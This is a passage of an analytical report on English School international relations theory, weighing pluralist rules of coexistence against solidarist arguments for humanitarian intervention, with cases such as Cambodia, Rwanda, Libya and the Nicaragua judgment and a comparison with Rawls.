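Rival states should usually prefer to agree on a specific practice rather than only on a formula, which each can claim to be keeping while doing as it likes. Even a specific practice can be disputed when a new case arises, because the parties have no common theory to settle it. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations forbids officials to open or detain a diplomatic bag, the sealed container in which an embassy sends its papers, but does not mention X-raying one. A government that thinks the rule exists to keep messages secret has reason to object to a scan, while one that thinks it exists to keep the mail moving may see no harm. In 1989 the UN's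 International Law Commission drafted an article forbidding electronic examination, but states never made it into a treaty.

Sunstein's category of incompletely theorised agreements overlaps with Rawls's categories. Almost any treaty between rival states will be incompletely theorised, because the states will not have agreed on a justification. It may also be a modus vivendi, if each state keeps it only for advantage, or closer to an overlapping consensus, if each thinks it right. Leaving the reasons unstated makes a treaty easier to reach but does not strengthen those reasons, so a government that wants to know whether the treaty will survive a shift in power still has to work out why the other side keeps it.

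In 2021, researchers in AI policy proposed using incompletely theorised agreements between two groups of experts, one worried mainly about present harms such as biased algorithms and the other about the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. The groups would set aside disputes they could not soon resolve and support policies they both wanted, for example against AI-generated disinformation. The researchers saw such agreements as stopgaps, and warned that they might break down at unforeseen points or be reduced to vague principles with no effect on policy. Agreement would be harder for rival governments than for these experts, who mostly wanted AI policy to succeed and posed no military threat to each other, and the warning about vague principles applies to governments at least as strongly.

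### What even thin rules presuppose

Rules of coexistence are not morally neutral, even though states can agree to them without sharing a morality. A treaty cannot create the duty to keep treaties, because someone could ask why states must keep that one. They must already accept that promises bind. By signing, each state also recognises the other's government as one that can make promises for its territory.

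Even a pure modus vivendi, in which each side acts only out of self-interest, may need a norm of keeping treaties. In Rawls's description, each side's interests include a reputation for honouring them. That reputation is useful only where other governments care whether a state keeps its word.

Nardin (2000), in *International pluralism and the rule of law*, goes further and calls the relationship between states under common rules a "moral" one, in which each state treats the others as independent agents with their own ends. A state may not use force to make others serve its purposes, though within limits it may use force to defend itself or others against a state that does. Nardin contrasts this with a relationship in which the strong use the weak and call their commands law. He says any actual association contains both to some degree.

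Nardin's reasons for valuing the rules come largely from Kant, and they are not neutral between regimes. In *Middle-Ground Ethics*, he writes that only a liberal account of legitimacy recognises the right of individuals to be independent. A one-party state will not accept that argument, but it can still support a rule protecting the independence of states, either because its leaders want no outside interference in how they govern or because its people remember being colonised.

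He also separates political authority from moral legitimacy, which makes it easier for hostile governments to deal with each other. A government may believe that another has no moral right to rule and still accept that the other's signature commits its country.

Some political moralities are still incompatible with the rules. A government whose doctrine requires it to spread a faith or a revolution by force cannot follow both the doctrine and the rules. The rules can also be hard on individuals, and people persecuted by their own government have good reason to think non-intervention is far from neutral. The claim that rules of coexistence require no shared political morality is therefore a limited one. States that keep the rules share some norms about how to treat one another, but they may share none about how a government should treat its people.

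### The coexistence test

The coexistence test is a set of five questions to ask about a proposed rule. The test is original to this report, though it draws on Bull and Nardin.

1. Does the rule serve an elementary goal? The goals are Bull's: safety from violence, reliable agreements and stable possession, which for states means settled jurisdiction. A tariff treaty may be an excellent idea and still fail here.
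2. Does it govern conduct that endangers other states? A government may detest the way its neighbour teaches history, but a rule about the school curriculum would fail unless the lessons threatened someone across the border.
3. Is it reciprocal? Each party should accept the limits it wants others to accept. Brown's argument about poor states is a reason to check also that each can make use of what it gets in return.
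4. Can each party accept it for its own reasons? A rule fails if it makes sense only to governments that hold a particular doctrine or are pursuing a joint aim.
5. Does it apply whatever the regime? A rule that gives democracies more rights than other states fails, and so does one that favours one-party states.

A rule that fails this test may still be a good one, and states may adopt it, but they would need a reason beyond the wish to live side by side, such as a common purpose or common values. States may also break a rule that passes.

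In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government made no public announcement until fallout had set off alarms at a Swedish power station. That September, states adopted a convention requiring a country to promptly notify others of a nuclear accident that could send significant radiation across its borders. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed. The duty is reciprocal, applies to every kind of regime, and concerns a danger to other states, so any state that fallout could reach has a reason to want it.

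It is less clear that the rule serves an elementary goal, since Bull wrote of violence and nobody had attacked Sweden. Control over a territory brings some responsibility for what crosses its borders, which is a better answer than stretching the goal to cover any serious threat to life. The International Court of Justice had relied on a similar principle in 1949, when it held communist Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships of mines in its waters.

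## The solidarist case for thicker rules and the pluralist reply

Rules of coexistence that protect states from one another can also protect a government that is killing its own people. The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975, caused well over a million deaths through execution, overwork and hunger. Vietnam invaded at the end of 1978 and took the capital within two weeks, justifying the war mainly as self-defence against border raids. Most governments condemned the invasion anyway. France's representative told the Security Council that it would be extremely dangerous to let foreigners overthrow a regime because it was detestable, since every government's survival would then depend on its neighbours' opinion of it. In September 1979 the UN General Assembly voted to let the Khmer Rouge's delegates keep Cambodia's seat.

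Cold War rivalry explains many of those votes, because Vietnam was a Soviet ally, but the French argument did not depend on that rivalry. Solidarists think a society of states that can reach such a result needs different rules.

### Basic rights and armed rescue

R. J. Vincent, one of Hedley Bull's students in Canberra, defended non-intervention in a 1974 book. In *Human Rights and International Relations* (1986), he argued that states should also uphold a few basic rights everywhere. The central one was a right to life, meaning both safety from violence and enough to live on. He wanted these rights to be a minimum for all societies, which could otherwise differ as much as they liked.

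Vincent kept his list of rights short to answer the pluralist objection that states do not agree about rights. States plainly disagree about elections and free speech, but a monarchy, a one-party state and a liberal democracy may all accept that nobody should starve or be murdered by the police. Including subsistence also changes who has to act, since rich countries must do most of the work through aid and trade. Vincent reserved armed intervention for extraordinary cases.

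Nicholas Wheeler took up those cases in *Saving Strangers* (2000). He set four conditions for a justified humanitarian intervention:

- There is a supreme humanitarian emergency, in which people will die in large numbers unless outsiders act.
- Force is the last resort.
- The force is proportionate to the harm it is meant to stop.
- The intervention is very likely to do more good than harm.

The list does not include a humanitarian motive, because Wheeler thought a state could act for selfish reasons and still deserve support, so long as its motives and methods did not spoil the result. On this view, other governments should have treated Vietnam's invasion far more leniently. He also found that the Security Council grew readier to authorise such interventions in the 1990s. Wilson, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *The English School in retrospect and prospect*, report his conclusion that humanitarian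 intervention had become a legitimate exception to the rules on sovereignty and force.

NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians, without authorisation from the UN Security Council. Some critics of the war, whose views Mertus summarises, thought Western democracies used humanitarian language selectively to justify projecting their power.

### Bull on order and justice

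Bull had made a similar complaint about selectivity in "Order vs Justice in International Society", a 1971 essay that Bell and Thatcher reprint in *Remembering Hedley* (2008). He distinguished three ideas of justice. Interstate justice gives states rights such as equal sovereignty. Human justice gives rights to individuals. Cosmopolitan justice concerns the good of humanity as a whole, which might take priority over individuals and states.

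Interstate justice is largely compatible with rules of coexistence. Human justice is harder to reconcile with them, because governments that recognise each other's jurisdiction also enter what Bull called a "conspiracy of silence" about how each treats its citizens. He saw several obstacles to breaking that silence. States had not agreed which rights people have or which matter most. They took up abuses when it suited them, as Gladstone's Britain did for the Sultan's Christian subjects, while other victims had no powerful state to support them. Help also had to pass through governments, so a donor sending money to a poor country could not decide in detail who received it without overriding the government there.

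The problem of reaching people through their governments is serious for Vincent, because the right to subsistence he defends depends largely on such transfers. Selectivity is less of a problem for Wheeler than it may seem, because failing to rescue some people is a poor reason not to rescue others. But it does weaken a claim to be enforcing law, since weak states have little reason to regard something as a rule if strong states apply it only to them.

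Bull acknowledged that international order involves injustice. International law accepts the results of successful aggression, great powers keep order partly at the expense of small ones, and the balance of power offends ordinary ideas of justice. He still thought that order came before justice in one sense, because people can secure justice of any kind only where some order already exists. But he did not conclude that order should take priority in every case, since a strong framework of order could survive a violent assault made in the name of justice. He also cited the Kenyan scholar Ali Mazrui, who argued that peace ultimately matters because human dignity does.

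Bull thought the danger of pursuing justice by force depended on how widely states agreed about what was just. When Britain suppressed the slave trade in the nineteenth century, it could cite the authority of the Congress of Vienna, and the disorder that followed was local and temporary. Without such agreement, intervention reopens questions that states had settled in order to live together. When India seized Goa from Portugal in 1961, its defence minister, Krishna Menon, justified the attack partly as a response to Portuguese aggression that had begun in 1510. If other governments adopted that reasoning, few borders would be safe from attack.

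Apartheid came closest to meeting Bull's condition in his time. Hoffmann (1986), in *Hedley Bull and his contribution to international relations*, quotes Bull's answer to the complaint that critics held South Africa to a double standard. Bull admitted that other governments also oppressed people, and thought outsiders should protest against that too. But he found no worldwide consensus against communist or military oppression comparable to the one against white supremacy.

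### The Hagey Lectures

Bull went further in his 1983 Hagey Lectures in Canada. According to *Re-evaluating the Contribution and Legacy of Hedley Bull*, he now held that the rules of the international community both give sovereign states their rights and limit those rights. He saw a growing capacity to sympathise with distant people, and he wanted states to act as "local agents of a world common good". This good was the common interest of the human species in maintaining itself, which he distinguished from the common interest of states.

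This view of sovereignty is very useful to solidarists. If states get their rights from the society of states, its members may change the terms, whereas outsiders could never justly reduce rights that states had by nature.

Many commentators see the lectures as a turn towards solidarism. Humphreys disagrees, at least in part, and thinks the wider vision was already available in *The Anarchical Society*, where Bull chose to concentrate on relations between states. Adam Watson, a diplomat who worked closely with Bull, recalls in Bell and Thatcher's volume that he had always personally favoured human rights but expected the world to consist of some 200 culturally diverse states.

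Bull remained cautious and still thought it too early for humanitarian intervention. He told his audience that states are notoriously self-serving and that others rightly suspect them when they profess to act for everyone. He had changed his account of where sovereignty comes from more than his view of what outsiders could safely do when states abused it. Wheeler and Tim Dunne argue that he was a solidarist all along, because the well-being of individuals was the basic moral concern of his theory. But they object that he relied on states to protect it, which gives everyday suffering less priority than crises that happen to interest governments.

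### Jackson's defence of non-intervention

Robert Jackson, a Canadian scholar who had studied African politics, gave pluralism its fullest moral defence in *The Global Covenant* (2000). He valued non-intervention because it protects freedom as well as peace. He thought that people are free only if they can govern themselves and make their own mistakes, and that outsiders who take charge of another people for its own good are practising paternalism. European empires had done this for generations while claiming to civilise their subjects. Decolonisation gave former colonies the same legal standing as the imperial powers, which Jackson considered a great moral achievement.

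He also denied that the society of states has a goal it ought to move towards. States have no common doctrine or master, and he thought they should have neither. Leaders still have moral duties, mostly of prudence and responsibility.

In a review of Jackson's *The Global Covenant*, Lu (2001) replies with a scene from Rwanda in spring 1994. Tutsis facing slaughter by Hutu extremists raised their arms to a Western camera crew and begged for help. Lu asks whether rescuing them would have been paternalistic. Jackson defends the rules because they serve freedom and equality, but here they would have done nothing for either. She adds that he treats political communities as more isolated from one another than they are, and is too hopeful about ordinary people winning their freedom unaided.

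Her objection defeats the claim that non-intervention always serves freedom, but it is a weaker argument that the rule caused the disaster. A new rule permitting rescue would not have made states willing to act. The UN already had about 2,500 peacekeepers in Rwanda when the killing began, and the Security Council voted to withdraw most of them. Dunne (2016), in *The English School and Humanitarian Intervention*, argues more broadly that outside powers in the 1990s were far more often unwilling to act than too eager.

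### Libya, 2011

After Rwanda and Kosovo, a commission funded by the Canadian government looked for terms for intervention that states could accept. In 2001 it proposed a "responsibility to protect", but left open what should happen if the Security Council was deadlocked. At a UN summit in 2005, governments accepted that each state must protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If a state manifestly failed to do so, others could act, but could use force only as a last resort and through the Security Council, even if it was deadlocked. Dunne notes that the great powers accepted the passage on force only on the understanding that it created no new duties.

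The first large test came in Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi had ruled since 1969. Protests in February 2011 became an armed revolt within days. The Council unanimously imposed an arms embargo and referred the violence to the International Criminal Court. By mid-March, Gaddafi's troops were nearing Benghazi, the rebels' main city. He said they would show no mercy to those who resisted, but offered to spare anyone who laid down their arms. The Arab League, most of whose governments were not democracies, had already asked the Council for a ban on flights.

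On 17 March the Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none. Russia, China, India, Brazil and Germany abstained, and all three African members voted in favour. The Council authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians under threat of attack, but it did not authorise anyone to remove Gaddafi. It also banned flights, called for a ceasefire and ruled out a foreign occupation force.

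French aircraft attacked Gaddafi's forces outside Benghazi two days later and stopped their advance. NATO then took command of a campaign that lasted until the end of October. In April the leaders of the United States, Britain and France wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. Their aircraft bombed command posts in the capital as well as troops near threatened towns, and France dropped weapons to the rebels. The African Union proposed a ceasefire, which Gaddafi accepted and the rebels rejected because it would have left him in power. On 20 October NATO aircraft struck the convoy in which he was fleeing, and rebel fighters caught and killed him. By 2014 Libya was in a second civil war.

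Dunne reports that supporters called the intervention a textbook case. The Council had agreed, governments in the region had asked for help, and Benghazi did not fall. A solidarist can add that it is hard to protect people from an army for long while leaving its commander in charge.

Opponents mainly objected that NATO did more than the Council had authorised. Richard Falk, an American international lawyer, argues that the use of force went far beyond what the abstaining states thought they were allowing, and that this reduced trust within the Council. A committee of the British House of Commons concluded in 2016 that a limited operation to protect civilians had drifted into regime change, and that the government had not properly verified the threat to civilians beforehand. Nobody can know how many people would have died in Benghazi without the intervention.

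The consequences for Syria are also disputed. In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a resolution condemning the Syrian government's violence. Dunne thinks the Council would have failed Syria even without the Libyan intervention. He is probably right about Russia, which had an ally and a naval base there. But South Africa, which had voted for Resolution 1973, abstained on Syria and complained that states had abused the Libyan mandate. Losing South Africa's support is more telling, because it was among the governments that solidarists had persuaded.

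Libya supports Bull's warning about consensus and adds a problem of oversight. The states on the Council had agreed to the protection of civilians, or at least agreed not to object to it, but they had no way to control how NATO interpreted that agreement. That November, Brazil proposed that the Council monitor how states use such mandates. Dunne himself calls for a "pluralist defence of responsibility" that would cover only the worst atrocities, on which governments agree, and leave aside the wider list of human rights.

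### Common dangers and state-centric solidarism

Solidarists have another argument, which does not depend on how governments treat their people. States cannot meet some dangers by leaving each other alone. In the 1980s, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people everywhere from ultraviolet light. A country that banned the chemicals at home was still exposed to the damage from their use elsewhere. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states agreed to cut production. Poorer countries got ten more years to comply, and from 1990 a common fund helped pay for substitutes. Members also stopped trading in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every member of the UN eventually joined.

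These rules reach into factories inside each state's borders, which is much more than coexistence usually requires. Yet no government had to change its view of democracy or rights to accept them. Barry Buzan calls such arrangements state-centric solidarism, in which states choose to cooperate well beyond the minimum and may come to resemble each other in some respects. He distinguishes this from cosmopolitan solidarism, which puts humanity's moral claims first. On his account the values involved need not be liberal. Wilson and colleagues mention Andrew Hurrell's example of the Holy Alliance, formed in 1815 by the rulers of Russia, Austria and Prussia. Its members agreed closely on how people should be governed and were ready to suppress revolutions abroad to protect monarchy.

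Buzan thinks pluralists have spent too much effort attacking the cosmopolitan version of solidarism. Even Wheeler, whose motives are cosmopolitan, wants states to carry out humanitarian interventions. In Buzan's view, most progress towards solidarism has come through the society of states and has not threatened to replace it.

Pluralists can answer that states facing a common danger may still disagree about who should bear the burden of removing it. Bull wrote in 1971 that no political process existed for working out the interests of humanity. He thought governments saw those interests through a "distorting lens", but that the private spokesmen for "the spaceship earth" had even less authority to define them. The ozone treaty was comparatively easy because industry could develop substitutes at a bearable cost. Climate change also endangers everyone, but states have found it much harder to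 agree on how to share the burden. Jackson and James Mayall, another leading pluralist, object more broadly to turning the society of states from a practical association into one with a purpose.

That broader objection goes too far. States can pursue one purpose in one treaty without giving the whole society of states a purpose, and they went on exchanging ambassadors as usual after 1987. Jackson also offers little on dangers of this kind. John Williams observes in *Pluralism, solidarism and the emergence of world society in English School theory* that the index to *The Global Covenant* has no entry for globalisation or economics.

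However, Buzan succeeds partly because of how he defines solidarism, and Yongjin Zhang finds that definition arguably too broad. If all cooperation beyond coexistence is solidarism, Bull's rules of cooperation were solidarist from the start, and hardly any pluralist would deny that states can make them. The ozone treaty shows that rival governments can build thick rules on a shared interest, but not that they would let others use force to hold them to a rule.

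### Two kinds of harm

Andrew Linklater distinguished rules by whom they protect. He called rules about which harms are unacceptable "harm conventions". International harm conventions, such as the ban on aggression, protect states from each other. Cosmopolitan harm conventions, such as the 1984 convention against torture, protect individuals whatever state they belong to, including from their own government.

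The two differ in who can waive the protection. A government can invite foreign troops onto its territory, which makes their entry assistance rather than invasion, but it cannot consent to torture on a prisoner's behalf.

Linklater thought cosmopolitan conventions had a better chance of wide agreement than most moral projects, because people who disagree about how to live are all vulnerable to pain, hunger and fear. Linklater and Suganami connect this with good international citizenship, which they treat as a means of reducing harm in world politics. A government can be a good citizen in this sense without converting anyone to its own form of government.

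Reciprocity supports some of these conventions much better than others. The Geneva Conventions protect captured soldiers as individuals, but each side in a war also holds some of the other's soldiers and can expect retaliation if it mistreats them. When a government tortures its own citizens, no foreign government suffers a comparable loss, so none has the same reason to insist on the ban. More than 170 states have joined the torture convention, but torture remains common in many of them.

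Pluralists would add that agreement about harm does not settle who may prevent it. Dunne finds that states condemn mass atrocities together more readily than they agree on what to do about them. Linklater's distinction is still useful because it separates the question of whether a rule concerns what happens inside a state from the question of whether it protects anyone outside, which arguments about sovereignty tend to merge.

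### Diversity as something to value

Jackson defends the independence of states as a condition of freedom. Williams thinks pluralists should defend diversity itself. In *Pluralism, the English School and the Challenge of Normative Theory* (2016), he complains that they have usually treated moral disagreement as a fact that sensible statesmen must manage. This is a reason for caution, but it does not explain why many ways of life would be better than one. It makes pluralism a second best, to be given up once people agree. Hurrell had already concluded that pluralism was no longer viable as a moral position, though it might still help explain how non-liberal states behave.

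Williams replies that the ethical diversity of human communities deserves to be valued and championed, but he denies that states are the right containers for it. People belong to several communities at once, such as a faith, a language group, a profession and a nation, and these may make conflicting demands on them. In his earlier article he draws on David Blaney and Naeem Inayatullah, who argue that the European settlement of 1648 never resolved how people with different beliefs could live together, and instead left each ruler to deal with the question domestically. Williams wants pluralists to look at such arrangements from the position of people with little power, whom scholars of diplomacy have often overlooked.

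This is a better moral case for pluralism than the argument from caution, but it gives governments less protection. A state that suppresses a minority's language or religion destroys some of the diversity that Williams values, so his pluralism may count against non-intervention in the cases where Jackson relies on it. Williams also needs some limit on which practices merit respect, since respect for difference alone would extend to a community that keeps slaves. Vincent's short list of basic rights could supply one.

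### Rivals or points on a scale

In 1992 Wheeler described pluralism and solidarism as rival accounts of international society. Jackson also treats them as irreconcilable, and Bull's 1966 essay had presented them as alternatives that states might have to choose between. Tonny Brems Knudsen, by contrast, agrees with Buzan that they lie on a single scale, and adds that states have combined them in many ways.

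That fits most of what states do together, because governments can add rules on ozone, trade or prisoners of war one at a time. But a scale measures how much states have agreed, so it helps little when they have not agreed and people are dying. Either outsiders may then use force without permission or they may not, and no intermediate rule satisfies both Wheeler and Jackson. In March 2011 the Security Council avoided that choice by authorising the intervention in Libya. In 1999 NATO's members knew that Russia would veto a war over Kosovo, so they had to decide whether to fight without the Council's approval.

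## Does a state's form of government affect its standing?

Pluralists hold that a state's standing abroad, meaning its right to sign treaties, govern its territory and live free from attack, depends on how it treats other states, not on how it governs its own people. Governments have endorsed this separation in treaties and declarations for centuries, though they have often made exceptions to it. The NATO members that went to war over Kosovo in 1999 all had elected governments, and some people have since argued, against the pluralist view, that a group of democracies is better entitled than other states to decide when force is right.

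### Whose realm, his religion

A later jurist summarized the Peace of Augsburg of 1555 as *cuius regio, eius religio* ("whose realm, his religion"). Bull thought that states adopted a secular version of this principle during the Cold War, applying it to social systems instead of churches.

The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 let princes choose their territory's religion, but only between Catholicism and Lutheranism, so a Calvinist prince had no clear protection. Subjects who did not share their ruler's faith could sell their property and leave. The Peace of Westphalia in 1648 added Calvinism and limited rulers' freedom by generally fixing each territory's public worship as it had stood in 1624. These settlements therefore tolerated a short list of doctrines and gave dissenters some protection. The modern claim that any form of government is acceptable goes much further.

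European governments also did not apply the principle to everyone. In the late nineteenth century they judged non-Western states by a "standard of civilisation" and, according to the chapter published by E-IR, ignored how much those states wanted recognition. Japan's domestic law, for example, affected its international standing. Under treaties that Japan signed from 1858, Western consuls tried their own nationals on Japanese soil. Japan rewrote its legal codes on European models, and Britain finally agreed in 1894 to give up its courts there from 1899.

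### The Five Principles and the Charter

Communist China and democratic India set out the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence in the *Agreement Between the People's Republic of China and the Republic of India* (1954, "The World and Japan" Database). The principles are respect for each other's territorial integrity and sovereignty, non-aggression, non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. They appear only in the preamble. The six articles deal with trade and travel between India and Tibet, including the mountain passes that pilgrims could use and the certificates that mule drivers had to carry. The agreement was to last eight years.

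India accepted Chinese authority over Tibet by signing an agreement that called it the "Tibet Region of China". But the two governments did not settle their border. China later told India that it had never recognised the McMahon Line, the frontier British officials had drawn in the eastern Himalayas. The agreement lapsed in June 1962, and the two countries were at war by October. Singh's *Three Agreements and Five Principles Between India and China* describes relations as frozen for about two decades afterwards.

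This failure is weaker evidence against separating a state's standing from its politics than it may seem. India and China quarrelled bitterly about Tibet and then fought over territory, but neither was trying to change how the other governed itself. Their experience shows, however, that a promise to respect jurisdiction means little when the parties disagree about who has jurisdiction.

The United Nations Charter of 1945 had already stated the principle in general terms. Article 2 bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members and bars it from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except when the Security Council takes enforcement measures. Article 4 opens membership to other "peace-loving" states that accept the Charter's obligations and can carry them out, and does not require them to be democracies.

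UN members did not always keep to this. In 1946 the General Assembly called General Franco's government in Spain fascist, recommended keeping it out of UN agencies and urged members to recall their ambassadors. Franco was still in power when Spain joined in 1955, along with fifteen other countries, including communist Hungary. The communists had won China's civil war by 1949, but the government they had driven to Taiwan held China's seat until 1971.

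Other members kept Franco's Spain and Communist China out of the UN partly because they were hostile to those governments' politics, but also because Franco had won power with Hitler's help and Chinese troops had fought UN forces in Korea. The members eventually let both governments in without requiring either to change its political system.

### The 1970 declaration and its exception

The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* (1970) states the principle most fully. Every state may choose its political, economic, social and cultural system without interference. States are equal "notwithstanding differences of an economic, social, political or other nature", and they must cooperate to keep the peace despite these differences.

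The same declaration commits states to promote human rights, and one clause comes close to setting a condition on how they govern. It protects the territorial integrity of states that respect self-determination and so have a government representing the whole people "without distinction as to race, creed or colour". A government that represented only a white minority could hardly meet that description.

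States acted on this exception. When Rhodesia's white minority government declared independence from Britain in 1965, it controlled its territory about as well as many new states did. The Security Council called on governments not to recognise it, and none formally did. In 1974 the General Assembly barred South Africa's delegation from taking part in its work, a few weeks after France, Britain and the United States vetoed the country's expulsion.

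A pluralist can say that these cases were about who counts as the people, not which constitution the people should have. The distinction is fair, but it still involves outsiders judging how a government treats its subjects. It seems more accurate to say that a state's standing has depended on its domestic politics in at least one respect, and that this caused little disorder because so many governments of different types agreed on it.

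### The Nicaragua judgment

The Sandinistas, a left-wing movement, took power in Nicaragua in 1979. The United States trained and armed the contras, who were rebelling against them, and mined Nicaraguan ports. In July 1985 Congress linked American support for the contras to Nicaragua's alleged breach of commitments on democracy and human rights, and found that the Nicaraguan government was moving towards "a totalitarian Communist dictatorship".

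In the *Military and Paramilitary Activities* case (1986), the International Court of Justice held that Nicaragua's political system could not legally justify the American actions against it. States must be free to choose their political systems, and it is unlawful to coerce them over that choice. A right to intervene against an ideology, the judges wrote, "would make nonsense of the fundamental principle of State sovereignty". Nor could the United States justify its actions by the size of Nicaragua's army, which Washington considered too large, because no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted one.

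The judges accepted that treaties can cover domestic politics. A state can bind itself to hold free elections, because it may use its sovereignty to limit that sovereignty. But Nicaragua had made only a political pledge, to its own people and to the Organization of American States. Even if the pledge had been binding, the organisation would have been responsible for monitoring it, and a breach could not have justified force. The judges reasoned similarly about human rights, which they said states should protect through the procedures in human rights treaties. They did not see how mining a port could serve a humanitarian aim.

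A group of states may set political conditions for its own members if those members agree to them. For example, the Organization of American States suspended Honduras after a coup in 2009, under a democratic charter that its members had adopted in 2001. Pluralists can accept such conditions, provided the group does not claim authority over states that never joined.

In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice asked whether governments had come to believe in a right to help an opposition whose cause they admired. It found that American officials had given ideological reasons for their policy, but that the United States' only legal justification was the collective defence of Nicaragua's neighbours. Nicaragua, which sympathised with rebels in El Salvador, had not claimed such a right either. These legal positions are good evidence of which arguments governments thought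 others would accept, but a poor guide to how governments would act. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and later in 1986 it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance with the judgment.

### Coexistence as a tactic

A government can profess coexistence and still hope to see the other side's system disappear. Nikita Khrushchev told the Soviet Communist Party's congress in 1956 that war with the capitalist states was no longer inevitable, but he thought the contest with them would continue. The party's 1961 programme described peaceful coexistence as a specific form of class struggle, and Khrushchev promised to support "wars of national liberation" against colonial rule. China's leaders, who had signed the Five Principles, attacked him for being too soft on the West.

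Soviet leaders did not extend coexistence to their allies either. They invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 and argued that no socialist country's sovereignty could override the interests of socialism as a whole. This left communist Czechoslovakia less secure against Soviet invasion than capitalist Austria. The United States also made an exception in its own region. In January 1962, at its urging, the foreign ministers of the Organization of American States declared Marxism-Leninism incompatible with the inter-American system and excluded Cuba's government.

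States can wage an ideological struggle without breaking the rules of coexistence. The Soviet Union could predict the end of capitalism, and the United States could pay for broadcasts into Eastern Europe, without either attacking the other. The UN General Assembly declared in 1970 that states must not organise or finance subversive, terrorist or armed activity aimed at the violent overthrow of another government. But it also allowed peoples resisting the forcible denial of self-determination to seek and receive support, and each superpower could describe the rebels it armed as such a people.

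Bull described a more troubling possibility, an order in which one party sees coexistence as only a phase before its own doctrine triumphs. Many medieval Muslim jurists allowed truces with non-Muslim rulers only for a limited time. The Ottoman sultans accordingly made peace with the Habsburgs for twenty years in 1606 and for twenty-five in 1699, but by the mid-eighteenth century they were agreeing to perpetual peace. Soviet doctrine softened too. In 1988 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze publicly rejected the idea that coexistence was a form of class struggle.

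These doctrines changed only after long periods in which neither side could win, and the Soviet doctrine changed when the country was in serious economic trouble. Other governments could not have counted on either condition. A state can still make agreements with a rival that calls coexistence temporary, but it should treat those agreements as a modus vivendi.

### Equal members or ranked members

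Liberals disagree about whether to treat all states alike. Simpson (2001), in *Two liberalisms*, called one position "Charter liberalism", after the UN Charter. Its adherents extend to states the toleration that liberals usually extend to individuals, so they regard every state as an equal, whatever its politics. Adherents of the other position, which he called "liberal anti-pluralism", want a state's rights to depend partly on its regime, with liberal democracies at the top.

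In *The End of the End of History*, Simpson (2016) thought his earlier account had missed some complications. The Charter protects domestic jurisdiction but almost immediately gives the Security Council ways around it, and anti-pluralists tend to want intervention in some countries and resist it in others. He compared pluralism and anti-pluralism with Michael Oakeshott's forms of association, on which Terry Nardin had built his theory. The Charter suits a practical association, while a league of democracies resembles a purposive one.

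Simpson's main example of anti-pluralism is a 2006 report for the Princeton Project by John Ikenberry and Anne-Marie Slaughter, which proposed a Concert of Democracies that could authorise force when the Security Council would not. States would select themselves for membership. The report envisaged Mexico as a member, and Simpson objects that the country's periodic elections apparently counted for more than the violence of its drug war. A deeper problem is that democracies would go beyond agreeing on rules for one another and decide whether to attack states outside the concert, which would have no say.

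He also reports a suggestion by Isobel Roele, another international lawyer, that the states Western powers attacked stood out less for being illiberal than for being "incorrigible". Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, governments that supported it kept citing the Security Council resolutions Iraq had ignored. Roele thinks Russia and China would be more willing to accept action framed in those terms. Her argument is close to pluralism, since it judges a government by the obligations it has broken rather than by its constitution. However, the change of wording may do little to persuade Russia or China.

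### How pluralism asks for less than Rawls

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls argued that liberal societies should accept non-liberal ones as equals if they are "decent". A decent society has no aggressive aims. Its laws secure basic human rights, which for Rawls include subsistence, security, personal property, freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience. Its officials sincerely believe that the law serves the common good. It need not hold competitive elections, but it must consult its members, and its officials must answer those who dissent.

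Rawls contrasted decent peoples with "outlaw states", which refuse to comply with the Law of Peoples. Some outlaw states go to war whenever it suits their interests. Others violate human rights at home, and Rawls allowed sanctions against these and, in grave cases, intervention. He placed "benevolent absolutisms" between decent peoples and outlaw states. They respect most human rights and are not aggressive, but they give their people no meaningful part in political decisions. Rawls held that they may defend themselves, but he did not count them as well-ordered.

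Pluralists agree with Rawls that states should keep treaties, stay out of each other's affairs and fight only in self-defence, but they disagree with him about what a government must do at home.

| Government | For a pluralist | For Rawls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peaceful monarchy that respects basic rights and consults its people | Full member | Decent people, tolerated as an equal |
| Peaceful autocracy that respects most rights but consults nobody | Full member | Benevolent absolutism, not well-ordered |
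| Government that keeps its treaties and attacks no one, but enslaves a minority | Full member | Outlaw state |
| Elected government that invades a neighbour for its oil | In breach of the rules | In breach of the rules |

The two accounts differ most in the third row. A pluralist may find slavery abhorrent, say so, and refuse to trade with the government responsible. But under pluralism, the treaties that government signs still bind its country, and other states may not invade.

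Rawls also wanted peoples to accept the common principles because they think them right, so that their peace would be more than a modus vivendi. Pluralists ask only that governments comply, even if out of fear or calculation.

The lower standard has a practical advantage because governments can usually tell whether an army has crossed a border. It is much harder to establish whether a foreign judge sincerely believes in the common good, and governments will be tempted to judge their allies decent and their rivals indecent. The drawback is that pluralism offers very little to the people in the third row.

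Someone might still favor Rawls's standard out of self-interest. If governments that mistreat their own people are also more likely to break agreements with other states, a state that ignores regime type takes a risk.

### Do democracies keep agreements better?

The best-known studies of this question concern military alliances. Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell (2000) compared what alliance treaties between 1816 and 1944 required with what the allies did when a war triggered those obligations. States kept their promises 74.5 per cent of the time. An earlier study had found that allies fought together in only 27 per cent of cases, but many of the treaties had not required them to.

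Leeds (2003) found that non-democracies were more likely to break their alliance promises in the same period, as were major powers and states whose power or political institutions had changed since they signed. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch (2004) instead found that democracies were less likely to come to an ally's aid. They argued that elections bring in leaders and majorities who may not want to keep their predecessors' promises. The United States followed this pattern, lawfully at each step, when it joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

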